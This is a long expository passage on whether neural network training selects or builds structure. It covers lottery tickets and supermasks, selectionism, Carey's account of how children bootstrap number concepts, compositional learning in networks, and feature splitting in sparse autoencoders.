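The initial weights have a larger role in the lottery ticket hypothesis than in the toy model of Lecomte and colleagues. According to the hypothesis, a large random network already contains a small part that is well suited to the task. A nativist could then say that training selects this part and does not have to build anything.

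### Finding a winning ticket

Engineers often prune a trained network, which means setting many of its weights permanently to zero. A network can lose more than 90% of its weights this way and stay as accurate as before. But when researchers gave the small network that remained new random weights and trained it from scratch, it usually did worse than the original. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that the outcome depends on the starting values. Their procedure has five steps:

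1. Initialize a network at random and save a copy of the weights.
2. Train the network.
3. Set the smallest weights to zero for good.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved initial values.
5. Train the smaller network.

Pruning works best in rounds that each remove about 20% of the remaining weights, so that seven rounds leave about 21% of them. A mask, m, is a list of ones and zeros that records which weights remain. The smaller network starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where θ₀ is the initial weights and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Frankle and Carbin call this smaller network a winning ticket if, trained alone, it matches the full network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer.

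"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" first tested LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and with 3.6% left it was still as accurate. When the same connections started from new random values, accuracy was already below the full network's with 21% of the weights left, while the original tickets did not fall below it until 2.9%. A ticket is therefore a combination of specific connections and their starting values.

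Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets moved further during training than the other weights, so the tickets' advantage does not come from starting close to their final values. The tickets are good starting points, but most of the learning still has to happen during training.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is only about what a random network contains. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork during ordinary training, but they say they have not tested this. The view that training selects rather than builds depends on this conjecture.

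### Rewinding to an early step

The procedure fails on larger networks with standard settings. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs:

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full network | 76.1% |
| Pruned after training, then reset to step 0 | 73.7% |
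| The same mask with new random weights | 73.4% |
| Pruned at random | 73.1% |

Resetting the weights to their values from slightly later in training solved the problem. The pruned ResNet-50 matched the full network if its weights were reset to their values from about the fifth pass through the data, 5.5% of the way through training. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so by then the network had processed more than six million, counting repeats. A smaller network, ResNet-20, needed only 500 steps, or 0.8% of its training.

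Frankle and colleagues explain this with a test of stability. They trained two copies of a network from the same weights, with the examples in a different random order for each, and measured the error along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. If the error does not rise along the line, both copies have ended up in the same low-error region. At high levels of pruning, the pruned networks matched the full network only when they passed this test. LeNet passed it from step 0, as did two larger networks when trained with a lower or more gradually increasing learning rate. The other networks passed it only after some training. Until then, the solution a network reached still depended on the order of the examples and not on the initial weights alone.

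Frankle and colleagues point out that "winning ticket" is no longer the right name for a subnetwork that starts from partly trained weights, because the term refers to winning a lottery at initialization. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a later variant, *learning rate rewinding*, which goes further by keeping the trained weights after pruning and restarting only the learning rate schedule.

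Results from rewinding weaken the nativist reading for larger networks. In those networks, the successful subnetwork starts from weights that training has already changed, and the same subnetwork with its original weights does hardly better than a random one.

### Accurate subnetworks with untrained weights

A stronger version of the hypothesis does without training the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took masks from trained networks and applied them to the initial weights. Without any training of those weights, a network for handwritten digits classified nearly 40% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose to about 80% when they kept only weights that were large after training and still had their initial sign. It reached 86% when they also replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign. They call masks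 that work on untrained weights supermasks.

The signs also mattered in ordinary tickets. Tickets with new starting values trained about as well as the originals, as long as each weight kept its original sign.

Zhou and colleagues then froze the weights and used gradient descent to learn the mask. In these results, the frozen weights in a layer all have the same size and differ only in their random signs:

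| Task and network | Learned mask, untrained weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two convolutional layers | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, six convolutional layers | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method gives every weight a score and keeps the weights in each layer with the highest scores. For the weight w from unit u to unit v, the score s changes by

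s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

Here Z_u is the output of u, I_v is the total input to v, and α is the learning rate. A subnetwork containing 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50, or 20.6 million weights, was 73.3% accurate, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. This again required weights of equal size. With the usual bell-shaped distribution, accuracy was about 68%. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

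*Slot Machines* (2021) selects each connection's weight from several fixed random values, instead of choosing whether to keep or remove a single weight. On handwritten digits, a LeNet reached 97.0% accuracy with two values per connection and 98.2% with eight.

### Building a weight from random numbers

These experiments found good subnetworks in particular cases. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved that they exist in general. For any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network with twice as many layers almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The random network in this proof might have to be far wider than the target, but *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) showed that a much smaller random network is enough.

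The improvement comes from the way the random network imitates a single weight. Malach and colleagues look for a random value close to the target, so halving the error takes about twice as many random values. Pensia and colleagues add up several values instead. Take the five random numbers 0.81, 0.62, 0.13, −0.28 and −0.45:

| Target weight | Closest single number | Best sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36 |
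| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 + 0.13 − 0.45 = 0.49 |
| −0.15 | −0.28 | 0.13 − 0.28 = −0.15 |

Five numbers have 32 possible subsets, and each additional number doubles that count. The number of random values needed to find a subset whose sum is within ε of a target therefore grows only with log(1/ε). In the network, an extra layer replaces one connection with many parallel paths, and pruning keeps the paths whose strengths add up to the target.

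Pensia and colleagues took a trained network with 397,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits and replaced each weight with a sum of random numbers, about 3.7 million in all. The rebuilt network was as accurate as the original, at 97.19%. Finding the right sums took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient method can be guaranteed to find the best subnetwork in every case, given standard assumptions about which problems are hard.

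Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to transformers without normalization layers in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*. An attention head's comparisons depend only on the product of its query and key matrices. Pruning just one of these random matrices cannot approximate an arbitrary target, but pruning both can approximate any product. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as the random heads grew wider.

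A wide enough random transformer of this kind should therefore contain both a close approximation of an induction circuit and circuits that copy the wrong token.

### Selectionism

Selectionism is the view that much of what people call learning is the selection of something the organism already had. The view is modeled on the immune system. In the 1940s, many biologists believed that an invading substance shaped antibodies to fit it. In the 1950s, Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet proposed instead that the body makes a huge variety of antibodies in advance, and the invader only makes the cells with matching antibodies multiply. They were right, and Jerne later suggested that learning in the brain might work similarly.

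The neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux applied the idea of selection to the growing brain. He proposed that the brain first produces more connections than it needs, and that neural activity then stabilizes some while the rest disappear. Gerald Edelman proposed a related theory in *Neural Darwinism* (1987), in which development creates many varied groups of neurons and experience strengthens the connections of those that respond usefully.

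In *Evolution, Selection and Cognition* (1989), the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, later a co-author of Fodor's, argued that biology had repeatedly replaced theories in which the environment instructs the organism with theories in which the environment selects from what already exists. He expected the same change in the study of the mind, with parameter setting in Chomsky's theory of grammar as the leading example, and saw no reason to keep "learning" as a scientific term.

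Selection resembles triggering because in both cases experience makes something available without supplying its content. But selection has an easier answer to Fodor's doorknob problem. An antibody multiplies because it fits the invader, which explains why the result matches its cause. A selectionist can say that experience with doorknobs likewise selects whichever random structure responds well to them. The genes also don't have to specify each structure, since a random process can generate the variety.

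The neuroscientists Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski objected in 1997 that activity also causes the developing cortex to grow new structure, which removing a surplus does not explain. This objection does not apply to supermasks, which only remove connections and never change the weights. Supermasks are therefore the case where selection from a random stock is most likely to account for learning.

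### How much information a mask can add

A mask for N weights consists of N yes-or-no choices, so it can hold up to N bits of information. If it keeps a fraction f of the weights, the limit is

N × [f · log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) · log₂(1/(1 − f))]

The mask for the random Wide ResNet-50, with 69 million weights and f = 0.3, could hold about 61 million bits. The labels for all the ImageNet training images would take about 13 million. In LeNet with 3.6% of its weights left, the mask could hold about six bits per remaining weight. These are upper limits, and nobody has measured how much of this capacity the masks use.

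The initial weights are random and independent of the task, so the search must be what fits the mask to the task. The search by Ramanujan and colleagues uses the same labels as ordinary training and nearly the same signal. In ordinary training, the gradient for a weight is (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u, and their rule multiplies this by the weight and applies the result to the score. Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the original procedure, which they summarize by saying that masking is training. The procedure mostly removes weights that were already moving toward zero, so it pushes them further in the direction that training was taking them. When they froze the removed weights at their initial values instead of zero, the networks generally did worse.

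A random network with N weights has only 2^N masks, so pruning it can produce at most 2^N different functions. Pensia and colleagues use this to show that a random network needs at least about d² · log(1/ε) weights for pruning to approximate any d-by-d weight matrix to within an error of ε. That is roughly the number of bits needed to write the matrix down, so choosing the mask takes about as much information as setting the weights directly.

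Choosing weights from a list and setting them through ordinary training differ only in degree. In *Slot Machines*, choosing among eight values supplies three bits per connection. Ordinary training with 16-bit weights also picks from a fixed list, with at most 65,536 values for each weight, but this doesn't mean that the trained weights were already present in the number format.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, use the same idea to explain why researchers have had so little success in finding tickets without training the full network. (Kumar also led the study of grokking as a shift out of lazy training.) Popular methods for pruning at initialization barely beat random pruning, and those that look at some data do no better than one that ignores the data altogether. Kumar and colleagues propose counting a mask learned from data as a set of additional parameters:

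effective parameters ≈ remaining weights + information the mask holds about the data

By this count, a winning ticket is much larger than it looks. Trying every possible mask would not avoid the problem, because choosing the mask that performs best on the data also puts information about the data into the mask.

In their experiments, subnetworks from the train-and-prune procedure could memorize more noisy examples than equally small subnetworks that other methods chose before training. This fits the theory, though memorization is an indirect measure of the information in a mask. The theorem covers networks that fit some of the noise in their training data, so it does not directly apply to language models that see each passage only once.

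*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) compares the solutions a network reaches after successive rounds of pruning. When rewinding works, a path connects the solutions from consecutive rounds without any rise in error, though in some cases error rises slightly between the full network and the first pruned one. The mask therefore seems to guide the new run back to the region the previous run found.

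*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) prunes networks trained on addition modulo 67. A *grokked ticket* is a subnetwork taken from a network that has already generalized. In every setup tested, these tickets generalized sooner than the full network. A mask taken after generalization can preserve part of the outcome of the competition between frequencies, so the second run probably starts with some of what the first one learned.

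### Whether the subnetwork represented anything before

A selectionist can accept all of this. A pathogen also adds information when it leads to the selection of one antibody over millions of others, even though that antibody already existed. Selectionism requires only that the selected item existed beforehand, however much information it took to pick it out.

A successful subnetwork's features generally did not exist before masking, even though its weights did. Suppose a hidden unit has weights 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7 for three inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. For the input (1, 2, 1), the total is 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.7 = 0, so the unit is inactive. If a mask removes the second weight, the total is 1.6 and the unit is active. The masked unit responds to a different pattern, one that no unit in the network responded to in this way before masking. In a deep network, such changes also affect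 the input to every later layer.

Ramanujan and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when they kept between 30% and 70% of a network's weights, and that the output became random as they kept nearly all of them. The full network therefore did not use the subnetwork's features before the search, although it could express them and they were perhaps partly decodable.

Features do exist in advance if pruning removes whole units and leaves the others intact. For networks with one hidden layer, Malach and colleagues proved that removing whole units is about as powerful as training a random-feature model. They also proved that neither method can efficiently approximate even a single unit for some choices of that unit's weights, whereas removing individual weights can.

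Selecting whole units chooses among features that already exist, so it has the limits of learning with fixed features. The proof of this covers only shallow networks, and a deep network might get further. Selecting individual weights can match a trained network, but it produces new features, which is a problem for the view that training only selects them.

In his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz proposed a test that can be applied to the claim that training selects a network rather than builds it. He argued that Hercules is in a sense innate in a block of marble if its veins mark out his shape rather than other shapes, even though a sculptor has to work to uncover him, but not if the block would take any shape equally well. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues describes a block without veins, because a single random network can with high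 probability be pruned to approximate every target network of a given size, including networks that classify dogs correctly and networks that misclassify every dog.

The original lottery tickets support the nativist view better. In LeNet, the comparison with new random weights showed that the starting values favored some subnetworks over others. But those subnetworks became accurate only through training, during which their weights moved further than the network's other weights.

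The immune system also does more than select. After an invader causes certain cells to multiply, the genes for their antibodies mutate rapidly and the cells compete again. The final antibodies can fit the invader far better than any in the original stock. Selection that alternates with new variation can therefore produce things that did not exist at the start, whereas Changeux's elimination of surplus connections can only reduce what was already there.

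## Feature composition compared with Carey's account of how children learn number

Carey's answer to Fodor starts from a small, structured stock of innate representations, not a large random one. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that infants have concepts such as OBJECT, AGENT and APPROXIMATELY TEN, and that children later build concepts that this stock could not express. Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after W. V. Quine. In an earlier essay, *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, Carey concedes that nobody can pull themselves up by their own bootstraps, but keeps the term partly because many people have argued that this kind of learning is impossible too.

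Neural networks also build complex features out of simpler ones, sometimes in stages that look like a child's. But Fodor's original argument allowed a learner to combine representations it already has. The comparison with Carey therefore depends on whether the networks do more than combine existing features.

### How children learn what number words mean

Infants have two systems that carry information about number. The first tracks small sets by keeping one mental symbol per object, so it represents three crackers roughly as "cracker, cracker, cracker". It holds at most three or four objects and has no symbol for the number itself. The second represents the approximate size of a set as a magnitude, much as the length of a line can stand for a quantity. How well it distinguishes two sets depends on the ratio of their sizes, so it cannot tell 10 from 11. Neither system can represent exactly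 seven. Toddlers also learn words such as "a" and "some" and the difference between singular and plural, which helps them learn the first few number words.

American middle-class children learn to recite the count list, pointing at one object per word, shortly after they turn two. They take another year and a half to two years to understand how counting represents number. At first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Carey calls it a placeholder structure, a set of symbols whose only content is how they relate to one another.

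Children learn the first few number words separately. A "one"-knower can hand over one object on request but takes every other number word to mean something like "some". The child learns "two" seven to nine months later, then "three" and sometimes "four". Carey suggests that the child stores a model of a set of each size and applies the word to any set whose objects match the model's one to one. A child classed as a "two"-knower on one test is classed the same way on the others.

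When the child counts three objects, the last word is "three", which the child already uses for sets of that size. This coincidence prompts the child to match the order of the words with the order of sets that grow by one object, and to infer that the next word in the list means one more. There is no "five"-knower stage, because the inference applies to the rest of the list at once. Carey concludes that SEVEN is a new primitive. The child did not define it in terms of earlier concepts, and it gets its meaning partly from its place in the list and the counting routine.

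### Whether the inference presupposes the concept

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, imagine twins, Fran and Jan, who can count to nine and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both infer that each word in the count list means one more than the word before it. Fran then learns the ordinary numbers, but Jan learns a list that starts again after "nine", so Jan calls ten cookies "none" and eleven "one". Both follow the rule they inferred, but Jan ends up with ten numbers arranged in a circle.

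Rips and colleagues think the problem is more specific than the general risk that an inductive inference will be wrong. Neither twin knows any number words beyond "nine" when drawing the inference, so "the next word" has no meaning past that point, and the twins are not choosing between two number systems. The meaning could be fixed by adding that the first number follows no other, that no two numbers have the same successor, and that every number can be reached from the first. But those are the axioms that define the natural numbers, and a child who knew them would not need the bootstrap.

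Rey's objection is closer to Fodor's. In *Innate and Learned*, Rey (2014) argues that a child cannot use an analogy without understanding it, and that bootstrapping only confirms hypotheses the child could already express. According to Pantsar (2021) in *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, Rey thinks the bootstrapping inference presupposes the relation "one greater than".

Carey replies that the child only has to notice that taking two objects from three leaves one, which the system for small sets can do. The child's inference covers a short list of number words, whereas the successor function generates numbers without end. Children connect the list to approximate sizes about six months after making this inference, and they work out later still that there is no highest number. This also weakens the example of Jan, because Carey does not claim that the first inference yields the natural numbers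 in general. The child therefore learns less from it, namely exact numbers up to the end of a list of perhaps ten words.

Carey would withdraw the claim that learning the integers increases expressive power if children turned out to have enough innate logic to define them. A 2012 computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues shows that such a definition is at least possible. The model started with the count list, concepts for sets of one to four, and general logical operations. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it had passed through the same stages as children and learned to count to ten. It learns in the way Fodor described. Carey objects that it learns each word independently, so it could in principle master counting without first learning "one". Carey also objects that its designers chose the 15 relevant primitives in advance.

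Carey cites Alex, a grey parrot, as evidence that a learner can make the inference without such a search. Irene Pepperberg had taught him to label sets of one to six objects, but never to count. Alex then learned names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody showed him which set sizes the new numerals stood for. The first time he was asked to label seven objects, he gave the right word. For eight objects, he said "seven" and immediately corrected himself. When he had to find the set of seven or eight among three sets of blocks, he was right 11 times out of 12. He got no feedback on his answers, so he cannot have confirmed a hypothesis by trial and error. However, Alex was a single bird with 30 years of training, and the results do not show what went on in his head before he answered.

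The philosopher Jacob Beck takes the circularity objection seriously but defends Carey against it. In Pantsar's summary, Beck relies on computational constraints, rules that a mind follows without representing them. The system for small sets opens one mental file per object, so its files match the objects one to one, but it needs no concept of matching. Bootstrapping can then turn what is implicit in the procedure into something the child can think about.

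In *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, De Benedetto and Poth (2024) accept that constraints narrow down what a placeholder could mean, but they ask how a learner gives it a new meaning. They propose that the learner repeatedly merges representations from different domains, as scientists do when they build models. They also think Carey never specified the mechanism precisely enough. Neural networks are useful here because researchers can compute every step of their learning.

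### Wheels, windows and cars

Chris Olah and colleagues gave the best-known example of composition in 2020, when they traced the weights of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its early layers detect edges, and the next ones combine these into lines and curves. Later layers detect parts such as wheels. One car detector takes its input from detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. Windows excite it in the upper part of its field of view and inhibit it in the lower part, and wheels do the reverse. The network also has separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which it combines into one that responds to both.

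These circuits come close to having logical structure. The car detector responds to windows above wheels, and the dog detector responds to a head facing either left or right. A defender of Fodor can accept that both are complex representations built from existing ones, and point out that a bus also has windows above its wheels, so the car detector does not define CAR.

Olah and colleagues studied a network after training, and its features may not have formed in the order of its layers. Theorists have since designed tasks that show how a network learns combinations during training.

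### Functions that a network can learn in steps

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets. The inputs were strings of 30 bits. The first target was a harder version of the sparse parity task, the product of ten of the bits. The second was the sum of that product and all the shorter ones leading up to it:

S(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

A five-layer network with 40 units per layer learned the second target almost perfectly but made no progress on the first with the same settings. Abbe and colleagues also measured how strongly the network's output correlated with each product in the sum during training. The correlations appeared in order, from the single bit to the product of all ten.

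The shorter products help so much because they let a learner find the ten bits one at a time. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten bits out of 30, but a learner that already has x₁x₂⋯x₉ as a feature only needs to find which of the remaining 21 bits to multiply it by. Building the whole product this way, testing one bit at a time, would take at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 checks. A network does not run these checks, but gradient descent benefits from the same shortcut.

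Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks whose units square their total input. Such a unit can multiply two features, since for bits of ±1

(x₁x₂ + x₃)² − 2 = 2x₁x₂x₃

The proof covers any sum of a limited number of products in which each product of two or more bits extends another product in the sum by one bit. It assumes that training proceeds layer by layer, and all the weights start at zero, so no useful feature is present by chance at the start.

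*The merged-staircase property* (2022) extends the idea to ordinary gradient descent on two-layer networks. Each new product may now introduce at most one bit that no earlier product contained. With few exceptions, networks can learn such functions from a number of examples proportional to the number of bits, which linear methods cannot do when the products are long. The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own fails the condition because it introduces three new bits at once. Such a leap is slow but possible, as the sparse parity experiments showed.

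These networks resemble the children in Carey's account more than the 2012 model does in one respect, because each step depends on the one before. But the target function already contains all the steps. Someone has to supply data in which the short products predict part of the answer, and each new feature the network learns is a product of features it already has.

### The random hierarchy model

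In language and images, the same thing can take many forms. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) built this into an artificial task called the random hierarchy model, which works like a small grammar. Each class can be written as any of m strings of s high-level symbols. Each of those symbols can in turn be written as any of m strings of lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and has to identify the class. Strings that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms, and no string stands for two different symbols.

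Take eight classes, eight symbols at each level, eight synonyms per symbol, strings of two and three levels. Every input then has eight symbols, and there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about

P* ≈ n_c × m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Two-layer networks, which they tested on grammars with two levels, needed a number of examples proportional to the number of all possible inputs. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially more data as the inputs grew longer, even when their architecture matched the grammar. The task therefore requires both depth and features that can change.

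To find out what the successful networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced strings in the input with synonyms and measured how much the activations changed:

sensitivity = (average squared change after swapping synonyms) / (average squared difference between two random inputs)

A value of zero means that the layer treats synonyms as identical. In the second and later layers, sensitivity to synonyms at the lowest level fell at about the same training-set size at which the networks began to classify new inputs correctly. In effect, the networks had recovered the hidden symbols that generated the data without labels for them.

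They could do so because synonyms, which are strings that spell the same symbol, have the same statistical relationship to the class. A network that groups strings by what they predict will therefore group synonyms together. P* is the training set size at which these correlations become distinguishable from chance. According to *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), a hierarchy designed without such correlations is practically impossible to learn, because the data needed grow exponentially with the length of the input.

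Cagnetta and colleagues report that a classifier learns all the levels together as the training set grows. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), by contrast, studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, and reports that their hidden activations became insensitive to synonyms at progressively higher levels as the training set grew. For a grammar with two levels, the number of examples needed to get the top level right at least half the time grew roughly as m³. Both studies compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not checkpoints of one network, so neither directly shows the order of events during training.

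A hidden symbol in the random hierarchy model is an "or" of "ands". If its spellings are ab, cd and ef, it means "a then b, or c then d, or e then f". It is therefore complex rather than primitive, and the network could express it from the start. The network still has much to learn from the training data, because 64 pairs can be sorted into eight groups of eight in about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷ ways. Gradient descent uses correlations to find the right grouping without going through the candidates. This is evidence against Fodor's premise that all learning consists of testing hypotheses, but not against the claim that learning produces no new primitives.

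### Broad distinctions before fine ones

In 2005, Rogers and McClelland presented a network that learned broad distinctions among living things before fine ones. Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained this order mathematically in 2019, using a linear network with one hidden layer.

Consider a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each also has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits this table into independent patterns, each with a strength s. If a is how much of a pattern the network has learned, then under gradient descent from small, balanced weights

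da/dt = 2a(s − a)

If every a starts at 0.001, the patterns reach half their final strength at these times:

| Pattern | Strength s | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.5 |
| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.5 |

Broad distinctions are stronger patterns because they involve more items and properties, and stronger patterns grow faster. Each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve, so the network seems to go through stages even though the equation never changes. Abbe and colleagues see a resemblance to their staircases, where the products also appear one after another.

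Unlike the staircase, which involves composition, this is differentiation. The direction that separates canaries from salmon is perpendicular to the one that separates animals from plants, and it grows from almost nothing without being built from that broader distinction. That makes it a better candidate for a new primitive than a car detector. A nativist can still answer, as Rogers partly conceded, that the modelers supplied the properties, and that "canary versus salmon" just means "flies and does not swim".

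Infants may follow a similar order. At the Cognitive Science Society symposium, the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies have ANIMAL before DOG and CONTAINER before CUP, so that a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL. But Mandler also held that babies build ANIMAL from a few innate spatial notions, as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. On this account, babies first compose ANIMAL from these notions and later differentiate it into concepts such as DOG.

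Carey thinks differentiation can be more radical than anything in these networks. Many children insist that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing, because they have a single notion of heaviness that covers both weight and density. Once they separate the two, they stop using the old notion, and it no longer makes sense to them. Pupils first learn the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" as a placeholder, then give it meaning using pictures in which boxes stand for volume and dots for weight. The linear network, by contrast, keeps the distinction between animals and plants and adds finer ones to it, which Carey would call enrichment of knowledge rather than conceptual change.

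### What a network could use as a placeholder

The cases line up with Carey's account as follows:

| Case | Existing parts | Placeholder | What is gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's counting | Small sets, approximate sizes, some grammar | The count list | Exact numbers above four |
| Car detector | Detectors for windows, bodies and wheels | None | An arrangement of parts |
| Staircase functions | Input bits, then shorter products | None | Longer products |
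| Random hierarchy model | Input symbols | None | Groups of synonyms |
| Animals and plants | Item and property codes | None | Finer distinctions |
| Modular addition | Arbitrary symbols | In part, the symbols | An order around a circle |

The table leaves out discontinuity because readers could take the word to mean the sudden improvement often seen in networks. Carey applies it to a transition that takes children well over a year, because the later system can represent things that the earlier ones cannot. A staircase network that has reached x₁x₂ has not yet formed x₁x₂x₃, but it already has both factors, x₁x₂ and x₃. This is consistent with Fodor's 1975 argument, as are the car detector and the synonym groups. Induction heads are similar, since they use previous-token heads that formed earlier.

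Modular addition comes closest to having a placeholder. Each number enters the network as an arbitrary symbol and gets its place on the circle only from its relations to other symbols in the addition table. The result is Jan's number system, which the network learns easily because the table includes sums that wrap around. But the network makes no inference like the child's. A symbol missing from the training data would not get a meaningful position, whereas a child who has worked out counting can apply "seven" correctly without having learned it separately. The network also has no second system of number to align its symbols with.

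Other networks do seem able to align structures. In the simulation with four unrelated sets of items, the hidden layer tended to group items by their role in their own set, even though the sets had no symbol in common. Monkeys can do something comparable. Carey describes four young macaques that learned, in separate tasks, to choose the larger of two groups of dots and the later of two symbols in an arbitrary list of 21. Larger groups and later symbols earned them more juice. The first time they had to choose between dots and a symbol, they picked the one worth more juice.

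Researchers also disagree about whether a placeholder has to be a word or another public symbol. Carey once thought that bootstrapping might be uniquely human because it required such symbols, but she changed her mind after the results with Alex and the macaques. *Language and mechanisms of concept learning* (2011), a commentary on Carey's book, argues that the process does not depend on language at all. If so, a vector inside a network could in principle serve as a placeholder.

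Language models learn early which tokens tend to follow which, so they might learn the order of "one, two, three" before they have any feature for quantity. The studies of pretraining described earlier did not test this. Researchers could give a test like the one Alex passed to a model that learns from both text and pictures. During training, they would leave every picture of seven objects without a number word but keep the full count list in the text. They would then check whether the model calls seven objects "seven".

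## Feature splitting and which features count as primitive

Carey's claim that SEVEN is a new primitive rests on an account of what children can represent before they learn to count. A similar claim about a network requires a list of its representations, because whether a representation is primitive depends on which others the network has. Sparse autoencoders produce a candidate list whose entries depend on the researchers' settings and even on the autoencoder's random starting weights.

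### How one entry becomes several

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) fitted dictionaries of several sizes to a one-layer language model. The smallest, with 512 entries, had one entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text. A dictionary with 16,384 entries had many more. The paper calls this feature splitting.

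The finer entries matched real differences in the model's predictions. When the digit entry was active, the model gave another digit a low probability, which is correct because the tokenizer joins neighboring digits into a single token. The smallest dictionary also had a general entry for "the" in mathematical writing, which made words like "denominator" more likely. A larger one had a separate entry for "the" in writing about machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. As the dictionary grew, some entries split while others merged, so they did not form a neat tree.

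In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. A small dictionary had a broad entry for San Francisco, where a larger one had a cluster of entries for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. The larger dictionary also had entries for particular chemical elements that the smaller one lacked.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would reveal and which smaller dictionaries summarize. But a commenter on Demian Till's blog post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* points out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation its own entry, which would be perfectly sparse and accurate but would discard all the structure in the data. So a larger dictionary is not always closer to the features the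 network uses.

### What the sparsity penalty rewards

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with colored shapes. Suppose a network has three features for colors and three for shapes. A dictionary with six entries can match them exactly, and each picture then activates two entries. A dictionary with nine entries can instead have one for every combination, such as "blue square", so each picture activates only one.

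If the features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, the separate entries for "blue" and "square" have a total strength of 2, while a single "blue square" entry can reproduce the same activations with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The nine-entry dictionary therefore has a lower penalty and no more error, even though the network has only six features.

The penalty can also leave gaps in a feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how a two-billion-parameter Gemma model represents the first letters of words. One dictionary entry seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where an entry for that specific word was active instead.

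The model still represented the first letter of "short". The "short" entry's direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as in the main entry. But the "short" entry was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" entry greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the entry. They call this absorption, because a specific entry has taken over part of a general one.

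Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The dictionary reproduces the activations for "short" as

(1 − δ) · f₁ + 1 · (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The general entry has strength 1 − δ and the specific entry has strength 1. The result is correct for every δ, but the total strength is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when the general entry is inactive. This calculation allows the specific entry's direction to be longer than 1. Standard training fixes its length at 1, but full absorption still reduces the total strength from 2 to 1.41.

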